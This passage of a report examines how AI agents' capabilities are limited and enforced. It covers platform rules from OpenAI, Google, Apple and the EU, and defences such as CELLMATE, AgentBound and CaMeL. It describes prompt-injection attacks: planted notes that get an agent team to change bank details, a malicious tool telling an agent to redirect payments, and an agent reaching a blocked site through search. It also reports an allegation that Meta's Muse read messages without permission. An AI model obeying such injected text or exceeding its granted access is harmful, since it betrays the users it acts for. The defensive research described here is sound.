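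Keeping the password out of the model's text stops an attacker from tricking the agent into revealing it, then using it later from another computer or trying it on the user's other accounts. But once the agent is logged in, it can do whatever the site lets the user do, so an injected instruction to forward the user's mail would work just as well on an agent that had never seen the password.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach to payments with Dots, the personal agents it launched in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. The dot therefore can't reach files on the user's own machine unless the user gives it another route to them. But it can reach a great deal through connected apps, with more than 4,000 available according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the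 Japanese version of the launch announcement. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts users connect.

In November 2026, OpenAI added a wallet that lets its Dots AI agents buy things without receiving the user's card number. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the wallet replaces the card details with a payment token. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan.

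This check is better than most permission prompts because the user sees a price and a list of goods, which are easy to compare with what they wanted, and the agent can't supply the fingerprint. However, OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process to their dots over time, so it doesn't present approval of every purchase as permanent. On 2 December it extended the wallet from its most expensive personal plan to American subscribers on the Plus plan, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*. Dots also became able to log in to websites through password managers.

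Sending email has followed a similar course. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* found that by June 2026, ChatGPT could send a message from a connected account once the user had reviewed it and clicked "Allow". When the reviewer asked Google's Gemini to do the same, it replied that it could not send messages directly. That suggests Google was still withholding the function, although a chatbot's description of its own abilities isn't very reliable.

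Businesses can loosen the approval requirement on OpenAI's workspace agents. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need a person's approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change that.

### Android's framework for agents

Google Play bars most agents from Android's accessibility interface, but in Android 17 Google added a separate framework that lets agents operate other apps. The agent works on its own virtual screen instead of taking over the user's.

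Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says the framework prevents automation inside work profiles, which are separate areas of a phone that hold an employer's apps and data. An employee who wants an agent to answer messages in a work app can't allow it through this framework. Google also lets authorised assistants read some data about the state of the phone, but nothing from the work profile.

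Employers can also turn off AI automation entirely on company-owned phones that they fully manage, and in the personal area of other company-owned phones.

Android kept work and personal apps apart before agents arrived, so Google had a boundary to use, as browser makers do with origins. But the boundary doesn't follow the data, so if an employee sends a work document to a personal account, an agent with access to that account can read it.

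### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Apple intended Full Disk Access, the Mac's broadest file permission, mainly for backup programs, but agents and many other apps now use it. In autumn 2026, a dispute about Muse, Meta's personal agent, centered on this permission.

The journalist Jason Aten claimed in *Inc.* that Muse had read and uploaded his private messages without permission. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) tried to work out what had happened. According to Meta, Muse can read messages only if the user grants it Full Disk Access and separately turns on a connection to the Messages app. Aten said he had explicitly declined that connection and later found it switched on. He also seemed to say that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again.

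Heer found this account confusing, and so did Jeff Johnson, a developer who tried to reproduce it. Johnson concluded that if Muse had uploaded the messages, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. This doesn't settle whether Muse ignored Aten's refusal to connect Messages. If Muse could still read the files after he withdrew access, macOS may have a security flaw. Muse might instead have copied the messages before he turned off the permission.

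Apple announced at the start of October that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the notice at length. Without naming companies, Apple said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. It also noted that access to messages affects the other people in a conversation, who never saw a prompt. The company expected the risks to grow as agents became more capable and autonomous.

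Gruber thinks many people misunderstand the permission because they are used to iPhones. Someone can accept every request from Muse on an iPhone without letting it read their email or encrypted messages, because iOS has no permission that would allow it. Doing the same on a Mac gives Muse access to almost the whole disk. Gruber suspects that many Mac users click "OK" because they assume Apple would never let them allow anything truly dangerous. If he is right, withholding a capability on one platform can make people less careful with a permission on another.

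Apple had already limited the damage that Full Disk Access could do. A developer quoted by Tsai noticed that macOS 27 had moved the file that stores a user's privacy settings, so an attacker with Full Disk Access could no longer change them.

The new controls appeared on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) describes new dialogs that explain the risk, and a way to give some apps access only to particular protected folders. The menu bar lists the apps that have Full Disk Access. A related setting covers apps that control other apps, and the user can choose which ones. Apple warns that an app allowed to bypass these protections entirely can see every window and record every keystroke.

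Apple has not withdrawn anything, although news reports such as *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* (Dent, 2026) presented the change as a restriction on agents' access to the disk. A user can still give an agent the whole disk, and Viticci expects experienced users to click through the warnings. He thinks agents might even become more popular, because people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with everything could share a single folder. That depends on those companies supporting the narrower option.

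The folder choice is probably the most useful part of the change, because people can more easily say which files an agent needs than judge the risks of disk access in general. The list in the menu bar should help people who turned the permission on months ago and forgot about it. It may help less with agents that run in the Terminal app, because they use Terminal's permissions and the list would presumably show Terminal instead of the agent.

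Viticci has some sympathy with the complaint that Apple's own Siri gets similar access without going through the same process.

### How long the limits have lasted

| Limit | Position when first documented | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads by OpenAI's browser agent | Not possible, October 2025 | Possible since mid-2026 |
| Financial sites in Claude in Chrome | Blocked, August 2025 | Claude asks first, though one page still lists them as blocked |
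| Adult and pirate sites in Claude in Chrome | Blocked, August 2025 | Still blocked in November 2026 |
| Purchases by Claude in Chrome | Claude asked first, August 2025 | Prohibited in the current guide |
| Purchases by OpenAI's agents | The model asked first, 2025 | The user approves with a security check, November 2026 |
| Automation in Android work profiles | Not possible, 2026 | Unchanged, but very new |
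| Full Disk Access for agents on the Mac | The user could grant the whole disk | The user can choose folders instead, in a test version |

Of the three outright blocks that date from 2025, one was lifted within nine months, a second seems to have become a prompt within fifteen, and the third, on pirate sites, is still in place. The makers probably lose little business by keeping it, since few people pay for an agent to visit such sites. Downloading a file or checking a bank balance is a much more ordinary request.

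This pattern fits the idea that competition leads makers to relax voluntary limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all offer agents that do similar jobs, and an agent that can't download an invoice looks worse next to one that can. But none of the makers gave competition as a reason. Anthropic's defences also improved greatly between the pilot and late 2026, and a company with no competitors might have relaxed the same limit once its test results were good enough. Atlas fits the competitive explanation better, because OpenAI justified the change by what the new browser could do and did not mention safety.

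By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their restrictions on purchases. Anthropic moved from asking about them to prohibiting them, and OpenAI added a stronger check. Mistakes with money are easy for users to notice and expensive to fix, so makers may have commercial reasons to be careful with purchases, even under competition.

Three blocks from two companies are too few to estimate how long such limits usually last. The sample also omits any undocumented limits and any functions that makers chose not to build and never mentioned. Some dates are only upper bounds, because a help page can change months after the product does, or not at all.

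## When does a refusal protect users, and when does it protect the platform owner?

Android's Computer Control function lets an AI assistant operate other apps in a separate virtual window. An assistant could use it to read the user's shopping list, open a supermarket's app in the background and order each item. In July 2026 only Google's own services, such as Gemini, could use Computer Control, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Google Play had already barred general-purpose agents from Android's accessibility interface, the other obvious way to operate other apps.

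Google had good security reasons to keep unknown agents from operating people's apps. But it let its own product, Gemini, keep that ability, so the decision also protected Gemini from rivals. Other platform owners face the same conflict of interest. Apple takes a commission on many sales in iPhone apps, so it may lose money when a website can do an app's job.

A conflict of interest doesn't make a refusal wrong. Mozilla has no app store commission to protect, yet for years it kept the same five hardware interfaces out of Firefox that Apple kept out of Safari. When companies with different interests refuse the same thing, the danger is more likely to be real. Computer Control is harder to judge because Google refused the capability to outsiders but made an exception for itself.

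### The case for open computers

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain made the best-known argument against giving platform owners this power in *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* (2008). He called a technology generative if all sorts of people could use it to make things its designers hadn't foreseen, without anyone filtering what they made. His main example was the Apple II, a home computer from 1977. Two programmers outside Apple wrote VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for such machines, without needing Apple's approval, and businesses started buying Apple IIs to run it. The first iPhone, thirty years later, ran no outside software except web pages, and when Apple let other developers in, it kept the power to refuse or remove their apps.

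Zittrain called products like this tethered appliances because the maker can still change them after selling them. He worried that others might use that power too. In a patent case, an American court had ordered EchoStar to disable video recorders already in customers' homes. A government that dislikes a function can likewise order one company to remove it from everyone's device at once.

Zittrain also took malware seriously and expected it to drive frightened users towards locked devices. As one remedy, he discussed dividing a computer into two zones, one for trusted software and important files and another for experiments, which the user could erase to start again. Like a sandbox, this denies dangerous capabilities to unknown software without anyone having to decide which software may exist.

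In his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. Manufacturers can only approximate one, he said, by adding software that monitors the owner, overrides their decisions, and is hidden so they can't remove it. He compared this to spyware. In a follow-up talk in 2012, he distinguished two ways to use the same security chip. He objected to letting the manufacturer decide whose software can start, but not to letting the owner choose whom to trust and having the chip report accurately who signed the software.

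By Doctorow's standard, the Mac's protection of system files is acceptable because the owner can turn it off, while the iPhone's ban on new machine code is not.

### One weak app

Platform owners reply that people who take risks with their own phones also expose others. Apple (2026) made this argument in May, when the Commission consulted the public on its draft plans for Android, and wrote that relying on individual consent would be like "letting the driver of a car decide whether the car should have brakes". If an attacker takes over an app that can operate other apps, the sandbox no longer contains the damage, and the attacker can reach the bank account, email and phone settings. The attacker can then impersonate the phone's owner to all their contacts, who never agreed to the risk.

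Apple also doubted that people would consent wisely. It cited a survey of 205 people about permissions for AI agents, in which 90% granted more access than the task required. When an agent wrongly claimed to need some data, 78.2% went along with it.

This is a good answer to Doctorow, whose argument is strongest when only the owner bears the risk. But it applies equally to the platform owner's assistant. Apple cited another study in which prompt injection worked against all 13 leading models tested, and that result doesn't suggest that an assistant is immune because its maker also wrote the operating system. Apple responded that the operating system's maker, unlike app developers, has an incentive to look after the whole device. That is true, but Apple also gains if rival assistants work badly.

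### What the Commission ordered

Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies, which the law calls gatekeepers, to let other companies use the same operating-system features as the gatekeepers' own services, free of charge. A gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity, if it justifies them.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what this means for AI services on Android. Its decision is binding, but according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026), this kind of procedure doesn't assess whether a company has broken the law and can't lead to a fine.

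In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Scott Morton (2026) makes the case for intervening. Most people carry one phone, so a company whose assistant works badly on Android has no other way to reach those users on the move. About 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android, and if most of them use Gemini, Google can learn from their requests and improve it while its rivals fall behind. Scott Morton admits that AI companies now compete at least as hard as search companies did when Google began signing exclusive deals. But authorities in Europe and the United States spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance in search, with little success, and she thinks prevention would be cheaper.

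ITIF, an American think tank, objected in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that the Commission was using rules about an operating system to reshape the separate market for AI services.

The order covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a security assessment.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do with it | May Google require certification? |
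| --- | --- | --- |
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of the current app and see what it shows | No |
| Wake-word detection | Start when the user says its name | No |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted, based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
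| Structured integration | Send a message or create a note through functions that apps provide | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Built-in models | Use the AI models that come with Android | No |
| Its own models | Run them on the phone with the same resources as Google's | No |
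| Background execution | Keep working while the screen is off | No |

Google must open these features in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The order also covers phones from other manufacturers. When Google adds something to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals the addition at the same time.

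### Consent and certification

The Commission's main safeguard is consent. Users decide which assistants to install and which features each one may use. Google may not make its rivals' settings needlessly cumbersome, a rule that Scott Morton traces to earlier cases in which platforms used repeated warnings to discourage people from choosing competitors.

For the five sensitive features, Google may also set non-commercial conditions on privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent organisations will certify the assistants that meet these conditions. Google has to publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, then decide each application within four weeks.

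This part of the order changed a good deal after the draft. Apple complained in May that the draft left almost everything to consent. ICLE's *Opening Pandora's Interface*, an earlier commentary from a law and economics centre, had warned that the law might protect what is on users' screens less well than it protected users from installing a bad app. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap*, an April 2026 think-tank briefing, proposed ordinary access for all apps and deeper access only for certified ones. The final order is fairly close to that proposal.

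### Google's objections

Two Google security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), welcomed the certification scheme but argued in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that it had serious gaps.

They were most alarmed that Google could not require certification for access to ambient data, which they thought would give unvetted apps "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". "Hidden" is debatable, because the Commission requires the same user consent and awareness for rivals as for Google's own services. Even so, the Commission's choice is hard to defend, because it lets Google vet an assistant before it can turn off Bluetooth but not before it can receive a live microphone feed.

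Kleidermacher and Liderman also objected to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification, even for screen automation. Doctorow would presumably approve of a bypass, but scammers could talk people through it. A waiting period like the one Google plans for unverified apps might help, but Google would have to persuade the Commission that the delay was necessary.

Their third objection was that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without Google's oversight. They wanted Google and phone makers to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation.

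Much of the evidence in their post concerns fraud in general, such as an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. It doesn't show how much fraud the Commission's order would add. Twelve security specialists signed the post, but several work for companies, including DEKRA and TrustCB, that test or certify products and might gain business from stricter certification.

Google had also warned in April that the changes would raise costs, according to Thurrott's *European Commission Outlines How Google Must Change Android for AI Services* (2026). The Commission replied that existing phones could already do everything it was requiring.

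In late September, Google appealed to the EU's General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reported. In July, the Court of Justice of the EU had upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google in *Google Android* (2026) for abusing its dominance, partly through agreements to pre-install its apps. That ruling is a reason to check Google's security claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

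### The opposite complaint

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis published six days after the decision, argued that the Commission had left Google too much control. The five restricted features let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it, and those are the most valuable things a rival could offer. Google will write the detailed conditions, approve the outside certifiers and choose who hears appeals. It can also revoke certificates, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could harm users.

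The conditions are also vague. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", for example, and its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI. Regulators can check whether a function works for outsiders much more easily than whether Google applied such a standard fairly.

These two accounts of who controls certification can both be largely right. An outside certifier can approve an assistant without asking Google, but only if Google has approved the certifier, and Google can later suspend the assistant. Google therefore has more control than its executives' post suggests. Whether it has too much depends largely on the conditions it publishes in 2027.

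### Four tests

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, and a company can want to protect both its users and its profits. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an owner with no competing product would have made the same rule. Four tests help answer this question.

One test is whether the rule also binds the owner's own software. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms so that other companies could no longer offer general-purpose AI assistants through WhatsApp's interface for businesses. This left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Some exceptions don't harm competitors. A system updater, for example, has to change files that other programs can't touch, and nobody sells a rival updater. But even an innocent exception can weaken security. When Apple exempted its own programs from other companies' Mac firewalls, malware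 could use those programs to send data past the firewalls.

An owner can also pass this test by refusing everybody, which treats competitors equally but leaves users with less. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) suggested that Google might respond to the order by cutting Gemini back to an ordinary app's privileges in the EU. Apple announced in June that it was postponing its new Siri AI there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an accusation the Commission rejected, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

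A refusal is more likely to protect users if the platform owner publishes a reason that others can check. In a 2025 decision about the iPhone, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper can't refuse other companies merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify its trust. A specific attack is a better reason. For example, Mozilla warned that USB devices weren't built to withstand malicious websites, and independent researchers later reprogrammed keyboards and mice through a browser.

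One test is whether qualified outsiders have a route to the capability that they can use in practice. Apple created an entitlement for rival browser engines in the EU, but more than a year and a half later no iPhone browser was using a rival engine.

One test is whether the limit is wider than the risk. Android's AppSearch is a central store of data from different apps. Scott Morton points out that only the phone's default assistant can use it, and that there can be only one default. A user who wanted to give a second assistant access would have to replace Gemini as the default. Giving fewer assistants access does reduce exposure, but Google could achieve that by vetting them, without making Gemini's position depend on keeping others out.

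### Google and screen automation

Before the Commission's order, Google's treatment of screen automation plainly failed the first test, because Google gave Gemini a function that it withheld from rival assistants. Google's published reason for withholding it was partly checkable, since researchers have thoroughly documented prompt injection. But prompt injection doesn't explain why Gemini was exempt. To explain that, Kleidermacher and Liderman claimed that third parties "do not have the same incentives" to protect users, which is close to the argument from trust that the Commission had rejected.

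Outsiders had a limited route to access. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* pointed out that phone makers already vet assistants and give some of them deeper access. But a small company would need a deal with each manufacturer, and a manufacturer might refuse for commercial reasons even if the assistant was secure. The limit was also broader than the risk, because it shut out well-defended assistants along with poorly defended ones.

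The danger was real, but Google had exempted its own products from the restriction. The order improves the route to access and narrows the restriction, but it is less clear that it fixes the exception for Gemini. The April draft required any vetting to apply equally to all developers, including Google's parent company, Alphabet. Apple objected that handing the vetting to an independent body "removes the referee from the pitch", but Google's Gemini competes with the apps Google would be vetting. The Commission's explanation of the final order mentions certification only for other companies' apps. Google could settle the matter by submitting Gemini to the same assessment and publishing the result.

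### Apple and Full Disk Access

When Apple announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, Heer worried that they would favour Siri, because he expected Apple to exempt it from the warnings that other companies' agents would trigger. In macOS 27, Siri can already use an app's information unless the user excludes that app, whereas a rival agent starts with no access. He thought a rival would struggle to compete no matter how good it was.

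Heer nevertheless doubted that Apple was acting to protect Siri. He couldn't imagine that people had been buying Apple's products for Siri, and he blamed Apple's existing restrictions for letting it stay bad for a decade. A Mac's owner already has to trust Apple with everything on the disk, because Apple writes the operating system, while giving Meta's agent access means trusting another company too. That is a security argument for treating Siri differently, although trusting Apple doesn't make Siri any harder to trick.

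Apple fails the first test here too, if Heer is right about the exemption. On the second test, Apple published its reason, but the facts of the Muse dispute that seems to have prompted the change are still unclear. Heer also found Apple's concern for other people in a conversation inconsistent, because iCloud backups by default store message histories in a form Apple can decrypt.

Apple does much better on the other two tests. An agent's developer doesn't need Apple's permission to request access, and the user can grant access to the whole disk or, in the test version, only to particular folders. Apple's favouritism matters less than Google's did on Android because Apple's users can give a competitor access after seeing a warning, whereas Google gave users no way to let a rival use Computer Control.

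In its reply to the Commission, Apple proposed a bigger change for phones, in which outside assistants would send sensitive requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system. That agent would limit the data they receive, check the actions they propose and ask the user to confirm where necessary. This could be safer than giving each assistant direct access, and Apple promised that rivals would get equivalent ways to start and display their assistants. But rivals would depend on Apple's software to interpret every sensitive request, so the arrangement would be fair only if Siri had to go through the same checks.

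## How can a refusal be enforced on an AI agent, and what does it cost?

A developer can try to stop an agent from sending email in three ways, which people often confuse. The developer can tell the model not to send email, leave the email tool off the list the model receives, or make sure that nothing outside the model will carry out a request to send email. Only the third is withholding. Later text can override an instruction, and an unlisted tool can still run if the model asks for it, which might happen if the model learns the tool's name from a file or an attacker's message.

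### Hiding a tool and withholding it

Sidik and Rokach's *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that relies partly on hiding tools from the agent. It predicts the type of task the user has in mind, such as summarising or web research, and gives the agent a list of tools for that type. Sidik and Rokach reasoned that an agent "cannot misuse a tool it does not know exists". AgentWarden also has a list of forbidden tools and checks each call before it runs.

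AgentWarden was tested on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which tools return text containing an attacker's instructions. Across 949 attacks, it lowered the success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 89.7%. AgentWarden reliably blocks dangerous tools such as the shell, but many of AgentDojo's attacks need only ordinary ones, such as a function for sending money.

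Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tried the reverse, letting the model see every function but use only those its current task needed. Alhindi ran the agent on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that lets a program act only by using unforgeable tickets, much like the ones Hardy proposed. Each function required its own ticket.

The test used AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks, with 249 attacks and 37 attack-free tasks, each run three times with GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held every ticket and 7% when it held only the ones it needed. The model still tried to carry out many of the attacks. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the model attempted without a ticket.

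Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with the restrictions and 68% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some tasks failed because the model tried to use a function that it could see but wasn't allowed to call. Also hiding the withheld functions would probably have prevented some of these failures by keeping the agent from wasting time on them.

Every attack that got through used only functions the task needed. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill. The ticket allowed a payment but didn't specify the recipient. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that attempted everything the attacker wanted, and the kernel then stopped 73% of attacks.

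### Other ways to the same result

Withholding a tool does little good if the agent can get the same result another way, whether through a shell or by some other route. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped a browser agent from going directly to a particular website, but the agent looked the site up in a search engine and clicked on the result. So many sequences of clicks can lead to the same page that nobody could list and block them all.

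An agent denied a capability can still reach it through another agent. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's invoices. Only one read email from suppliers, and that agent had no access to the bank. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two on its own. Alhindi then sent the team an invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. In 7 of 40 runs, the agents passed the note along until the coordinator, which could edit the firm's list of payees, made the change.

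Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. No bank details changed in another 40 runs. This worked because the team needed only those four facts from each email. A team that had to summarise a customer's complaint would need the customer's own words, including any instructions hidden in them.

### Limiting which sites an agent can use

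Google has built a limit of this kind into Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, based on the boundary that browsers already draw between origins. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design. The design assumes that an attacker can put instructions on a malicious site, in an advertisement or in a user review, and that these instructions may take over the model that plans the agent's actions.

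For each task, the planning model proposes the origins it wants to use, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant. The function doesn't see web content, so an attacker can't influence it directly through a page. It sorts the origins into two sets:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may see.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

An agent that looks up a recipe and orders the ingredients might be allowed to read the recipe site but act only on the supermarket's site. Chrome wouldn't show it an advertisement from an unrelated origin on either page. If the agent tries to visit a new origin partway through the task, Chrome checks whether that origin is relevant before loading it. Chrome also limits model-written web addresses to known public ones, because an address can contain private data.

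Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that the right balance was hard to find before Google saw how the limits affected users' tasks, but doesn't say what the agent could read outside that set.

In this design, the browser enforces the boundary, but a model helps decide which origins fall inside it. Chrome vets new origins with a variant of its "User Alignment Critic", a second model that normally checks whether the agent's proposed actions serve the user's goal. An origin outside the sets is therefore withheld unless it passes this check, which depends on the user's task.

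Google offers up to $20,000 to people who find serious ways past these boundaries, but Parker doesn't say how many attacks the design stops or how many tasks it disrupts. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described much the same protections to business customers, also without these figures.

### Buying a coffee maker for under $50

A single origin can cover very different actions. An agent that can act on a shop's site can put a product in the cart, but it can also buy something expensive. Meng and colleagues designed CELLMATE to tell such actions apart.

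When an agent changes something on a website, the browser generally has to send the site's server a request that identifies the action. CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that checks these requests. Rules about clicks would be useless for this, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it. The website's developers provide an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder". They or another trusted party also write rules that allow an action, forbid it, or allow it on a condition.

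A language model then chooses the rules that fit the user's task. It receives the user's request and the available rules but no web pages, which keeps attackers from influencing the choice. The user confirms or adjusts the rules, and they stay fixed for the session unless the user changes them.

In an example adapted from the paper, a user asks an agent to buy a particular coffee maker on Amazon if the total is no more than $50. The user confirms rules that let the agent view the cart, change it, and place an order of up to $50.

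| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load pictures from Amazon's image server | Passes | Amazon's developers listed the server as trusted |
| Put the coffee maker in the cart | Passes | The user allowed changes to the cart |
| Order it for $45 | Passes | The total is within the limit |
| Order it for $60 | Fails | The total is over the limit |
| Order a second one for $45 | Fails only if the user also set a limit of one order | Each order is within the price limit |
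| Open the user's mailbox | Fails | The task doesn't involve that site |
| Order a $45 phone charger instead | Passes | The rule checks the total, not the product |

An attacker who wrote a misleading product review might therefore get the agent to buy the wrong thing, but couldn't get it to spend $500 or read the user's mail. Amazon's developers could write a rule that also checked the product, but they would have to think of it in advance.

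Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so CELLMATE checks the price by reading the total from the checkout page and storing it. If the agent changed the quantity and ordered immediately, the stored total could be wrong, so Meng and colleagues added a component that delays the agent until the page has updated.

They assume that attackers can write text on trusted sites, or run a site that the user sends the agent to by mistake, but don't control the trusted sites. They also assume the agent can't read local files or change the browser's settings.

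CELLMATE's blocking was tested on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, using 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. The user's task involved only reading and commenting on problem reports, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Each script needed an action outside the rules, so the test doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted actions, such as making the agent post a harmful comment.

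Choosing the rules was a little less reliable. Three language models picked exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories. On 32 shopping tasks that needed a detail such as a price limit, they got both the rules and the details right 81–97% of the time. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A user who reads the rules before confirming them might notice such a mistake.

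CELLMATE slowed page loading by 7–15%. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could still complete with CELLMATE running.

### Tools that are themselves malicious

Chrome's design and CELLMATE both protect an honest agent from hostile web pages. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. The programs that supply these tools, called MCP servers, often run on the user's computer with all the agent's rights.

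AgentBound's approach comes from Android. Each server comes with a manifest, a file listing the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. When the agent starts the server, the user fills in the details, such as which folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a kind of sandbox that blocks any access the manifest doesn't list or the user's details don't cover.

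One of the malicious servers in the tests was presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps, but it sent its requests to an attacker's computer. AgentBound blocked this because the server had permission to contact only Google's address. AgentBound stopped two of the four servers in one public collection. In another, it stopped six of the ten servers and some of the attacks by a seventh.

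The attacks it missed stayed within the permissions or didn't need the computer's resources. For example, the description of a server that provided the time also contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The agent would make those payments with a different tool, which already had permission to make them.

To spare developers the work of writing manifests, Bühler and colleagues also had language models write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were accurate, but that figure is based on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable, because most developers didn't reply and a few were still discussing theirs. In the researchers' own, more thorough check of 48 manifests, 28 exactly matched the versions a person had written, and most of the rest differed by one capability.

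AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few tenths of a second when a server started. As with CELLMATE, no one has published how many tasks agents complete with and without it. A server will fail if it needs a folder that nobody thought to allow.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes an agent decide on its steps before it reads anything that might contain hostile text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides planning and reading between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. The second reads untrusted material but can't call tools or change the plan. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the steps.

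Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The first model writes a plan to open the file, find the amount and the payee, and make the payment. The second model reads the file and supplies the two details. If the bill also contains an instruction to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, the agent won't send them, because the plan has no step for sending email.

But a forged bill could still name the wrong payee. CaMeL therefore also labels data from untrusted sources, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL's security policies use these labels to decide which tool calls to permit. A policy could refuse any payment whose payee came from a file, but that would also block payment of the genuine bill unless the user confirmed the payee.

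CaMeL's protection depends heavily on these policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that use false data instead of obvious instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies, and 23.1% with its normal policies. A strict version, which also tracked how untrusted data affected the agent's choices, stopped all the attacks. But according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define for real situations than for a test.

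Tracking choices matters because a plan can have branches. If a plan has different steps for hotels rated above and below four stars, a false rating can send the agent down the wrong branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to teams of agents and finds that there, too, untrusted data can select among the steps the planner wrote but can't add new ones.

Planning without looking is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner must anticipate every window that might appear. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo's tasks. Their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. They left out CaMeL's data policies because a click gives a policy little information to check.

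### Access that outlasts its purpose

An agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it all day. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that access should end when the part of the task that justified it is over.

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a system for coding agents. A written contract lists the files an agent can use from the start, those it can request, and those it can never have. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting that affects two files, so it starts with the first and requests the second. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary handle that lets the agent open the second file. When the program's tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file again without a new grant.

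The agent can't extend its access by claiming that it still has work to do, because PORTICO responds only to events from trusted sources, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a person's approval.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of expiry by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never cancelled it. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it confirms that expiry works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old access.

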